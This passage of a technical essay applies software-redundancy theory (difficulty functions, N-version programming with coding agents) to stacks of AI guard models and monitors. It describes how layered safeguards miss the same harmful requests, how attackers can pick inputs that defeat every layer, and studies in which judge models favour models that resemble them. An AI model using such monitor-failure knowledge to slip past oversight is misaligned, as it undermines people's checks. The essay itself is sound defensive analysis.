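Two NASA researchers had meanwhile worked out why programs written without any contact should fail together. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) consider all the programs that a given kind of programmer might write from the specification, and define θ(x) as the proportion that fail on input x. They call θ an "intensity", but it is now known as the difficulty function. Writing two versions separately then amounts to drawing two programs at random from that population.

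For any one input, the two draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)². In use, the input also varies, and the probability that both fail is the average of θ² over all the inputs the system might receive. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Failures would therefore be independent in a population of bad programs where 30% fail on each input, but not in a population of excellent programs that are weak on a few inputs.

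Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs, and a program's probability of failure, θ, is 0.01 on nine of them and 0.5 on the tenth. A single program fails on average 5.9% of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.059², or 0.35%, of the time. The actual rate is the average of θ², which is (9 × 0.0001 + 0.25)/10, or 2.5%, about seven times as high. This happens even though the programmers have not copied from each other, because if the first program has failed, there is an 85% chance that the input was the hard one. The second program then fails 43% of the time instead of 5.9%.

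The variance also determines the correlation ρ from the formula for two layers. If m is the average of θ, then ρ = Var(θ)/(m(1 − m)), which is 0.39 in this example. For the 27 student programs, ρ was only about 0.018, but its effect was large. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, two programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. If failures were independent, that rate would be about 0.5 in a million, the square of the average failure rate, so joint failures were some 26 times more common than under independence. The average pair still failed together about 54 times less often than a single program failed. Diversity therefore improved reliability considerably in this experiment, but by far less than the factor of 1,400 that multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

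Adding more versions does not remove the problem. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions a majority-voting system would need to fail less than once in a billion inputs, if each version fails on two inputs in ten thousand. The system would need five versions if they failed independently, but seventeen with a difficulty function that never exceeds 0.1.

Inputs differ in difficulty partly because people tend to make mistakes in the same places. When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were very similar. The structure of the task can also make inputs differ in difficulty. Bishop describes a program that outputs "true" if any one of several conditions is true. A wrong value for one condition is masked whenever another is true, so it can affect the output only when all the others are false. If that happens on 1% of inputs, the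 visible failures of two programs all fall within that 1%, and they coincide a hundred times more often than chance predicts even if the internal errors are independent. The missile problem contained many such conditions, so Bishop suspects it was close to a worst case. That may limit how far the size of Knight and Leveson's result carries over to other software, though programs with little of this masking also failed together.

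### Two methods with different weak spots

The formula assumes that both programs come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each version come from a different method, such as another programming language or way of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

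The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. It is negative if each does well where the other does badly, and then both fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the ten-input example, suppose the second method also has one hard input with θ = 0.5, but a different one from the first method's, so the two methods are equally reliable on average. Eight inputs then contribute 0.01 × 0.01 each and two contribute 0.01 × 0.5 each, so the joint failure rate is 0.0108/10, or about 0.11%. This is about a third of the rate that independence predicts and 23 times lower than the rate for two programs from the same method.

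Negative covariance is rare in practice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the covariance was positive for the Knight and Leveson programs. It was negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call "rather a contrived" case. But a second method can help even without negative covariance. The joint failure rate of a mixed pair equals the average of the joint failure rates of the two same-method pairs, minus half the mean squared difference between the difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B. Any difference between these functions brings the mixed pair below that average.

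Two programs from A may still be the better choice if method B is much less reliable, as with a weak guard model from an outside company. A designer usually can't calculate in advance which choice is better, because estimating θ for one input requires many independently written programs. Littlewood and colleagues extend the warning to functional diversity. Different sensors and actuators are a good reason to expect that the hardware will not fail together, but a designer needs separate evidence that the people who designed the processing behind them found different cases difficult.

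### Difficulty in a safeguard stack

For AI safeguards, θ(x) can stand for the proportion built by a given method, including its training data, base model and written policy, that would miss the harmful request x. If separate staff train two guard models on the same examples, the models are two draws from one population, like two of the Irvine programs. Because different people build them, the draws are independent for any one request, but some requests are still harder than others for both models. To get a different θ, the developer has to change something that affects which requests the safeguard misses.

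The model also shows what happens when an attacker chooses the input. The table pairs the first layer from the example above, which misses 5.9% of requests on average, with each of three second layers. The last column assumes that the attacker has found the request most likely to get past both layers.

| Second layer | Misses alone | Both miss, random request | Both miss, attacker's best request |
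|---|---|---|---|
| Same method | 5.9% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Different method, different hard request | 5.9% | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| Misses 10% of every kind of request | 10% | 0.59% | 5% |

The third layer is the least accurate on its own, but it complements the first much better than a second layer built by the same method, because it still catches 90% of the requests that are difficult for the first. A developer who picked the second layer by overall accuracy would choose the wrong one. Developers should first check how well a candidate does on the requests that the existing layer misses.

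Developers can measure this correlation more easily than aircraft engineers can, because AI safeguard layers fail much more often. If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests, a test set of 10,000 should produce about 25 joint misses if their failures are independent and about 260 if ρ is 0.5. However, the measured ρ will hold only for the kinds of request in the test.

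## The same experiment with AI coding agents

Knight and Leveson's programmers were people, whereas most layers in an AI safeguard stack are learned systems. A closer test would be to have language models write the programs and to count the failures those programs share. Coding agents made such a test cheap enough to run in 2026. A coding agent is a language model inside a harness, which is software that lets the model read files, run commands and correct its own work. The agent can therefore write a complete program from a specification.

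That June, safety engineers on a mailing list disagreed about what to expect. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, warned that language models might share weaknesses, as people with similar education do. Jones (2026), in the same thread, expected programs written by different models (Chinese and American ones, for instance) and in different programming languages to have less in common.

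### Forty-eight programs for the missile problem

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the original missile-launch specification from 1986. They used five harnesses and 23 models, and each model wrote one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, giving 69 combinations. The agents also received 15 sample inputs with outputs, a function for comparing decimal numbers and a short instruction that suggested no algorithm.

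Forty-eight programs passed the 200-case acceptance test. In 12 of the other 21 combinations, the agent never delivered the required program. In the remaining nine, five programs crashed and four gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. As in the 1986 experiment, they counted failures by comparing the outputs with those of a reference program, which they had checked with 82 unit tests.

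Twenty-seven programs never failed, and the average program failed on 387 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for the students' programs. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. That gives z = 29.20, far beyond any reasonable threshold for rejecting independence.

A reader might conclude that the agents' failures were less correlated than the students', since 429 is only 3.7 times the expected number and the students' 1,255 was about ten times theirs. This would be a mistake. The count treats an input that defeats two programs the same as one that defeats eighteen, and roughly 85 of the 115 expected coincidences come from one poor program that failed 10,469 times. The totals that Ron and colleagues publish fit a simple pattern:

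| Programs | Inputs on which they failed |
|---|---|
| 27 | none |
| 16 | the same 419 |
| 1 | the same 419, plus about 550 that defeated no other program |
| 1 | the same 419, plus 10,050 that defeated no other program |
| 2 | the same 10 |
| 1 | about 435 that defeated no other program |

This breakdown is a reconstruction, but it exactly reproduces their results for groups of three programs, so it is very probably right. It implies that two programs picked at random failed together on about 57 inputs in a million, about one-seventh as often as a single program failed. For the students' programs, the fraction was one fifty-fourth. The correlation ρ is about 0.15, compared with 0.018 in 1986. The agents wrote better programs than the students did, but adding a second agent-written program gave less extra protection.

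### One mistake about circles

The 419 shared failures come from two of the 15 launch conditions, numbers 9 and 14, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points (the circumcircle) instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, these circles have very different sizes. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

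Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems too generous to the agents in this case, because the question of whether three points fit inside a circle is clear, and the programs checked something else. The explanation better fits conditions 3 and 10, which concern the angle between points. A program can measure either the inner or the outer angle. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but the number-comparison function treats nearly equal values as equal, so they can give different answers in borderline cases. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in such cases. A clearer specification would remove the angle faults, but dealing with the circle faults requires a programmer who knows about flat triangles or a test that includes them.

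Programs shared the circle mistake despite every difference that Ron and colleagues had introduced between them. Identical failures occurred in 10.6% of pairs written in different languages (81 of 761) and 10.9% of pairs written in the same language (40 of 367), so changing the language made practically no difference.

Changing the agent seemed to have a larger effect. Identical failures occurred in 9.6% of the pairs from different agents and 15.4% of the pairs from the same agent. However, none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on this problem, and most of their pairings count as "different agents". Without Codex, the figures are 17.4% and 20.5%, so most of the apparent benefit of mixing agents came from including Codex. Each harness ran its own list of models, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, and Ron and colleagues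 give no breakdown by model.

### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote within each. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. Of the groups, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. No group failed more than 419 times. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

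The reconstruction shows where that improvement came from. Of the 387 failures in an average program, about 230 were on inputs that no other program failed on, and voting removed all of those. Nearly all the rest, about 157, were circle failures, which voting reduced only to 131. A group fails on the circle inputs whenever at least two of its members have the mistake. Of the 48 programs, 18 (37.5%) have the mistake, and 31% of the groups include at least two of those 18. If more than half of the programs had contained it, voting would have made circle failures more common. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs.

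### The share of the possible gain

An experiment with one specification and one dominant mistake is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for earlier models. Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each combination of model, language and prompt style produced five programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more, covering both ordinary inputs and edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

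To compare voting with what independence would allow, they define *redundancy effectiveness*. Call a program or a group reliable on a problem if it passes every test. For a set of groups,

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of the members alone) / (reliability with voting if failures were independent − average reliability of the members alone)

A value of 1 means that voting achieved all the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that it achieved none. If program i fails Fᵢ of the T tests, the calculation for independent failures uses Fᵢ/T as its probability of failing any one test. The calculation then finds the chance that a majority passes one test and raises it to the power T.

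Suppose there are three groups of three programs and 30 tests. Each of the first two groups has one faulty program and two perfect ones. The third has two faulty programs, each of which fails three of the 30 tests, including one that both fail. If these two programs failed independently, the chance that both would fail a given test would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the chance that they would never fail the same test in 30 would be 0.99³⁰, or 0.74.

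| Group | Average member alone | Voting, if independent | Voting, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty program | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| One faulty program | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Two faulty programs, one shared failure | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0 |

The actual gains are 0.33, 0.33 and −0.33, which add up to 0.33. The possible gains add up to 1.07, so effectiveness is 0.31. Voting worked perfectly in two of the three groups, but one coincidence in the third cancelled half of their combined gain.

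These are the results for the real programs:

| How the group was built | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| More than one model | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| More than one language | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| More than one prompting style | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Going from three programs to five hardly changed the share of the gain. Changing the model helped most and changing the prompt helped least. Each of the twelve models did better grouped with other models than with more of its own programs. The choice of partner also mattered a lot. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. One pair of weak models had a negative value with five programs, meaning that voting made it worse.

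Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs that failed in different ways sometimes had the same flaw. In one problem, about the arrangement of values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the layout. A different set of tests might have made those programs fail together.

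Effectiveness measures diversity and doesn't show which group is best. Groups built from one model were more reliable on average than mixed groups (0.92 against 0.90 with three programs), because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so made up more of the same-model groups. The most reliable pair of models reached 0.97, and GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Average reliability rose only from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. By the paper's counts, about 68% of the admitted programs passed every test. Nogueira and colleagues don't explain how that fits with the average reliability of 0.88 for one program, so the comparisons between kinds of group are more dependable than the absolute figures.

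### Useful, and far from independent

Nogueira and colleagues' results are close to Ron and colleagues', even though their conclusion that the independence assumption does not hold for current language models sounds like the opposite verdict. In the missile experiment, a program picked at random had a 0.56 chance of never failing, and a group of three had a 0.68 chance. Independent failures would have given the group a chance of about 0.89. The group therefore gained 0.12 of a possible 0.33, an effectiveness of about 0.37, which is a little lower than the 0.43 that Nogueira and colleagues found.

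The verdicts on voting differ because the studies used different baselines. Ron and colleagues compared a group with an average program, and by that measure voting is clearly worthwhile, since it avoids the occasional very bad program, such as the one with 10,469 failures. Nogueira and colleagues compared voting with what independent failures would predict and with the best single model. An engineer who can't tell in advance which program is good should prefer the vote. One who knows that a particular model is much better than the others may do as well using it alone, as with GPT-OSS in one study and Codex in the other.

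An engineer who multiplied the programs' failure rates in the missile experiment would have claimed that failures fell more than a thousandfold, but they actually fell threefold.

### Dissimilar programming languages

According to a National Academies Press volume, US nuclear guidelines from 1996 said that systems should differ in programming language, hardware, function, signal and design for their diversity to be adequate. The guidelines also accepted a single language where the systems performed different functions.

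Programming language made little difference in the two studies above. It had no visible effect on the circle mistake. Jones also analysed the missile data in *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on his blog Shape of Code. He found no significant difference between languages and observed that mistakes and assumptions tend not to depend on the language. In the contest problems, changing the language modestly raised effectiveness, from 0.37 to 0.44.

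The chess engines in Acher and Jézéquel (2026), *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, suggest a reason. Claude Code and Codex built 34 engines in 17 languages, from Rust to Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands. The agents followed the same conceptual plan in every language but adapted its structure and chose different details. Acher and Jézéquel did not measure shared failures, but if the plan carries over between languages, a misunderstanding in it should too, while slips in the details may not.

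A third study found a much larger benefit. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on three small contest problems, counting a pair of programs as failing only if both failed. On one problem, they removed the less reliable programs until the average failure rate fell to 5 in 100,000. A C++ program paired with a Java program then failed 44,378 times less often than a single program, while two programs drawn from the whole pool, regardless of language, failed 4,790 times less often. If programs failed independently, the factor would be 20,000, so the C++ and Java pair did better than independent programs would.

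Almeida and colleagues themselves advise caution with such figures. Once the weak programs are removed, a single kind of remaining fault can dominate the calculation and inflate the result. If the few faults left in the C++ programs happen to be triggered by different inputs from those left in the Java programs, the factor becomes enormous, but it depends on a handful of faults in a very simple task. The missile problem, with its 15 conditions, is closer to a real component, and the mistake that mattered there was unrelated to the programming language.

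Almeida and colleagues also paired the models' programs with old ones that people had submitted to a contest website before language models were common. On a divisibility problem, with an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000, pairing a human program with a model's program improved reliability by a factor of 407, compared with 212 for two human programs and 119 for two models' programs. Mixing two methods helps when they find different inputs difficult, as people and models seem to.

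On this evidence, a developer should give priority to using different models, and use different languages where doing so is easy, mainly to protect against faults in a compiler or in the handling of memory and numbers. A difference in language alone should count for almost nothing in a claim that two programs will fail separately. Preckshot also ranked language last among the software attributes. The prompting results matter more for AI safeguards, where a developer can easily make two guards by giving one base model two different instructions. In the contest problems, that kind of difference helped least.

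### A right answer and no opponent

These experiments are limited as evidence about safeguards because nobody can write a reference program that decides whether a request is harmful. Each problem in the experiments has a correct answer that a reference program can compute, so once somebody notices the circle mistake, one extra test case exposes it in every program.

The inputs also came from random generators and test suites rather than from an attacker. In the missile experiment, voting cut failures by a factor of three on random inputs. If an attacker knew about the circle mistake and deliberately sent one of the 419 inputs, a program picked at random would fail 37.5% of the time and a group of three would fail 31% of the time, so voting would remove only a sixth of the failures. The average gain in these studies is therefore probably an upper limit on what similar redundancy would achieve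 against an attacker.

The models in these studies wrote programs, so a single coding mistake recurred on every input that the mistake affected. A guard model judges each request separately, and two guards' errors may overlap more or less than the errors in two models' programs. The evidence on this comes from giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

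## Models from different developers and the mistakes they share

An AI developer can license a guard model from another company, or use a competitor's language model to monitor its own, much as a nuclear operator buys a second protection system from a different supplier. This helps only to the extent that the two models fail on different inputs. Researchers have tested this by giving the same questions to models from many developers and comparing their mistakes.

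### When both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three sets of model answers. Two come from public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models. These leaderboards rank models by how many test questions they answer correctly. For the third, 20 models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

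For each pair of models on the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on the questions both had answered wrongly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict. The models in some pairs were almost identical. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Nuclear buyers face a similar problem when two suppliers sell the same circuit board under different labels.

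The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but exam writers usually include options that match a common misunderstanding. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but part of that agreement comes from the way the questions are written.

The 60% figure has a bigger limitation for safeguards, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, not how often both fail. If two models each get 20% of questions wrong and their failures are independent, both fail on 4% of questions, yet they could still give the same wrong answer on all of those. A guard can miss a request in only one way, so the relevant measure for a pair of guards is how often both miss the same request, and the leaderboard percentages do not give a value for ρ.

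### Developer, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues also estimated which features make two models agree more. On Helm, which includes many commercial models, whether two models came from the same company made little difference. Two models of average accuracy chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and about 62% if they came from the same one. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rose to about 74%.

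On Hugging Face the order was reversed. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points and sharing a network design added about 8, while the same rise in accuracy added 5. In the résumé ratings, sharing a company had no clear effect. Using a second vendor therefore seems to add some diversity, but the amount depends on which models are available.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link between accuracy and shared mistakes using a measure of their own. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, and Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) corrects for that. It starts from the observed agreement, c_obs, which is the average probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. It compares this with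 the agreement expected of two unrelated models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)·w

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and w is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). CAPA is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, their expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.28. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more often than unrelated models with the same accuracy would.

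CAPA is closer to what a safeguard designer needs. For a yes-or-no decision with definite answers, it reduces to an older measure called error consistency, which equals ρ when the two layers have the same miss rate.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with group accuracy on both test collections and in all 14 subjects of the larger one.

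Better models can make better backups even if their mistakes are more correlated. Take two layers that each miss 5% of harmful requests, with ρ = 0.3. Together they miss about 1.7%. If a new generation halves each layer's miss rate but ρ rises to 0.5, the pair misses about 1.3%. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated job market. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the best-suited applicants when each used a recent model from one of the five companies, even though those models were more alike than models picked at random.

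A model's family is an unreliable guide to which errors it shares with other models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from Google's Gemma family shared more errors with a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family than another Qwen model did, the opposite of what the researchers expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared language models acting as judges on two datasets and found that the effect of belonging to the same family differed between the datasets. Retraining one judge with a different random seed, about the easiest way to add diversity, added only 0.11 to the effective number of judges.

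### Judging a model that resembles the judge

Monitors such as OpenAI's safety reasoner judge whether what another model wrote is acceptable. Goel and colleagues tested whether judges are more lenient towards models like themselves. They had 39 models write free-form answers to exam questions, and nine judge models then marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key.

Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of this arises because more accurate models tend to be more similar to a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

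Kim and colleagues describe how a judge that makes the same mistake as a model marks the model's wrong answer as correct. A monitor from another company could fail in the same way if it and the monitored model both treat a dangerous passage as ordinary chemistry. Using an outside monitor removes the most obvious form of favouritism, in which a model marks its own work, but not the others. Goel and colleagues caution that they have shown only an association between similarity and lenient marks. To prove that similarity causes the leniency, they would need a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

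### The effective number of channels

Correlations become easier to interpret when converted into an effective number of channels, which is how many independent channels would do the same job as the correlated ones. Suppose N channels each produce a score with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, whereas the average of M independent channels would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives

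M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied this to language models choosing the true answer from two options, on questions that invite common misconceptions. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, so ten copies count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent copies. Adding more barely helps, because M cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 1.5. They also let copies of one model bet against each other in a simulated market. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with anything from 5 to 40 copies, while a single copy was right 70.2% of the time.

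Models from four different families had an average correlation of 0.40. Ten of them count as about 2.2.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found much higher correlations between vendors. It asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The models' errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. At the average of 0.77, three vendors' models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Leaving out the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the result.

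| Where the correlation comes from | ρ | 3 channels count as | 10 channels count as | Most that any number can count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters (middle of Spiro's range of 0.1 to 0.3) | 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Models of different families, true-or-false choices | 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Copies of one model, true-or-false choices | 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Three vendors' models, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

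The forecasting figure probably overstates the models' shared weaknesses. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three are off by 0.7 in the same direction, although none made a mistake. Some of the measured correlation comes from shared bad luck like this. Luck cannot explain all of it, because the human crowd on Metaculus had about half the average squared error of the best model (0.084 against 0.161), though the crowd may also have had more recent news. The human correlations come from separate research, so they too allow only a rough comparison with the models.

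The formula can also mislead when a stack acts as soon as any layer objects, because it describes an average, while such a stack misses a harmful request only if every layer does. Two layers with ρ = 0.5 count as 1.33 channels. If each misses 5% of harmful requests, 1.33 independent layers would miss about 1.8%, but the exact formula for two layers gives 2.6%. An effective number is a useful warning against counting layers, but it should not replace the joint miss rate.

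If the correlations for true-or-false choices also held for safeguards, using models from different vendors would be worthwhile. Two copies of one model that each miss 5% of cases would both miss 3.5% of cases, compared with 2.2% for two models from different families. Using different families would remove more than a third of the joint misses, but leave nearly nine times as many as independent layers would.

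A simpler change did almost as well in the market experiment. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. But in the programming contests, varying the prompt was the least useful kind of diversity. It is unclear why the two results differ, so a developer who relies on different instructions for two guards needs to measure the effect.

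### Choosing a model that fails differently

If vendor names are a poor guide, a buyer needs another way to pick a model with different weaknesses. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to find one in the models' ordinary writing. Compression programs shorten a file by exploiting the patterns in it. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. With C for the compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is

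(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

If x and y compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 800 bytes together, the distance is 400/500, or 0.8. If they compress to 600 bytes together, it is 0.4.

Tieman and Markou collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and calculated this distance for all 703 pairs of models. They also shuffled the bytes within each answer and recalculated the distances. They then subtracted the values predicted from the shuffled distances, which left the part that depends on the order of the text.

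They then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks, asking every question five times. For each pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They subtracted the agreement expected by chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. This measure suits safeguards better than the leaderboard percentages because it rises when two models fail together more often.

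Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer failures. After Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between writing distance and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. Excess agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 in the closest band of pairs and 0.086 in the most distant. It showed no such decline when the pairs were sorted by difference in meaning (0.141 against 0.139).

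The effect is modest. A rank correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks, and the most distant pairs still failed together more than chance would predict. The result also depends on the analysis. Before the correction for shuffled text, larger distances were associated with slightly more shared failure, and one simpler way of controlling for accuracy reduces the correlation almost to zero (−0.026). Tieman and Markou gave reasons for their choices but did not test whether a group of distant models performs better than a group of close ones.

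The fact-checking study offers limited evidence that a second check might help more when its errors are less similar to the first's. Replacing a judge's verdict with that of a second arrangement of models gained 10 points when the two had the least similar errors and only 3 when they had the most similar errors, but the comparison covered just six arrangements.

A developer with labelled harmful requests can directly count how many the models jointly miss. Compression distance is more useful earlier, when narrowing a list of vendors, because it needs only samples of each model's output.

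### Why the mistakes coincide

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the right remedy depends on which of them matter most.

Models may share mistakes because some questions are hard for any model. Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly and found nearly the same similarity at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest. Tieman and Markou also found some excess agreement after correcting for tempting wrong answers. But the difficulty function describes inputs that are hard for every model, and these cause joint failures whatever the reason. It matters more whether an input is hard for everyone or only for systems built from the same material. If people or fixed rules can handle the input, the developer can add them as a channel.

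Overlapping training text may be another cause, since every large developer trains on much of the public internet. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes the effects of shared data mathematically. Some errors come from randomness in the training run, and training again on the same data with a new seed can remove them. Others come from gaps in the data. If a kind of case never appears in the training sample, the learner has no information about how to treat it, and every model trained on that sample may get it wrong.

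If one attack style makes up one in 10,000 of the examples that a developer might collect, a sample of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none of it. If the sample does miss that style, a second model trained on the same sample has the same gap. The chance of missing it falls to 14% with 20,000 examples and to about 1% with 46,000. A second vendor's private collection of attacks may therefore be more useful for safeguards than its separate staff. These figures assume random sampling, which cannot find attacks that nobody has invented yet.

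The mathematics shows that shared data can cause joint failures, but not how much of the measured correlation it explains. None of the studies of real models discussed here changed only the training text.

In preference training, a developer trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one in each pair that people or another model preferred. Begin and colleagues compared published versions of the same model from before and after this training. For the Tulu 3 models, the error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 at the smaller size and from 0.47 to 0.75 at the larger one.

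This is good evidence about copies of one model, but weaker evidence about models from different vendors. Preference training may make a model more decisive, so that its copies give the same answer more consistently. Begin and colleagues found that lowering the randomness with which a model picks its words also raised the correlation, to 0.85. Showing that preference training makes different companies' models alike requires comparing models across companies, which Goel and colleagues did on a small scale. Similarity between a Falcon model and a Llama model was 0.04 without instruction training and 0.17 with it. They suggest that the increase comes from developers fine-tuning on similar instruction data.

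The same small comparison included Falcon Mamba, whose network processes text differently from the transformer design behind nearly all large language models. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data. But their results for the instruction-trained versions suggest the opposite: Falcon Mamba's similarity to the Llama model was only 0.07, less than half the Falcon transformer's. Because the comparison included only one model with an unusual architecture, it doesn't firmly support either conclusion.

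Developers also train on other models' outputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists this, along with overlapping text and shared test suites, among its reasons for treating vendor labels as weak evidence of independence. Goel and colleagues showed how closely a model can follow another's labels by training larger models on two-choice questions that a smaller model had labelled. They also trained versions of the larger models on the true answers. On questions those versions got wrong, the models trained on the smaller model's labels were right 42% of the time when the label was correct, but only about 12% of the time when it was wrong. Mistaken labels would presumably pass on in the same way, so if two vendors use the same popular model to label their examples of harmful text, both guards may inherit its mistakes.

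The four causes probably act together, and there isn't enough evidence to rank them. A buyer can still ask about each one. The vendor should be able to say which base model it started from, who or what labelled its examples, and where it got its attacks.

### From exam questions to harmful requests

All of these studies measured forecasts, ratings or answers to questions. Several features of safeguards could make their joint misses more or less common than these results suggest.

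Most of the models were general-purpose. Training two such models further to act as guards could make their mistakes less alike if their developers collected different examples, or more alike if both developers used the same public datasets of jailbreaks.

An overall error correlation also mixes missed trips with spurious ones. Two guards might refuse the same harmless questions about medicines but miss entirely different attacks. On a test with many medical questions, their errors would look highly correlated, although each guard catches the attacks the other misses. Guards that miss the same attacks can also look uncorrelated if they refuse different harmless questions, so a developer needs to calculate ρ on harmful requests alone.

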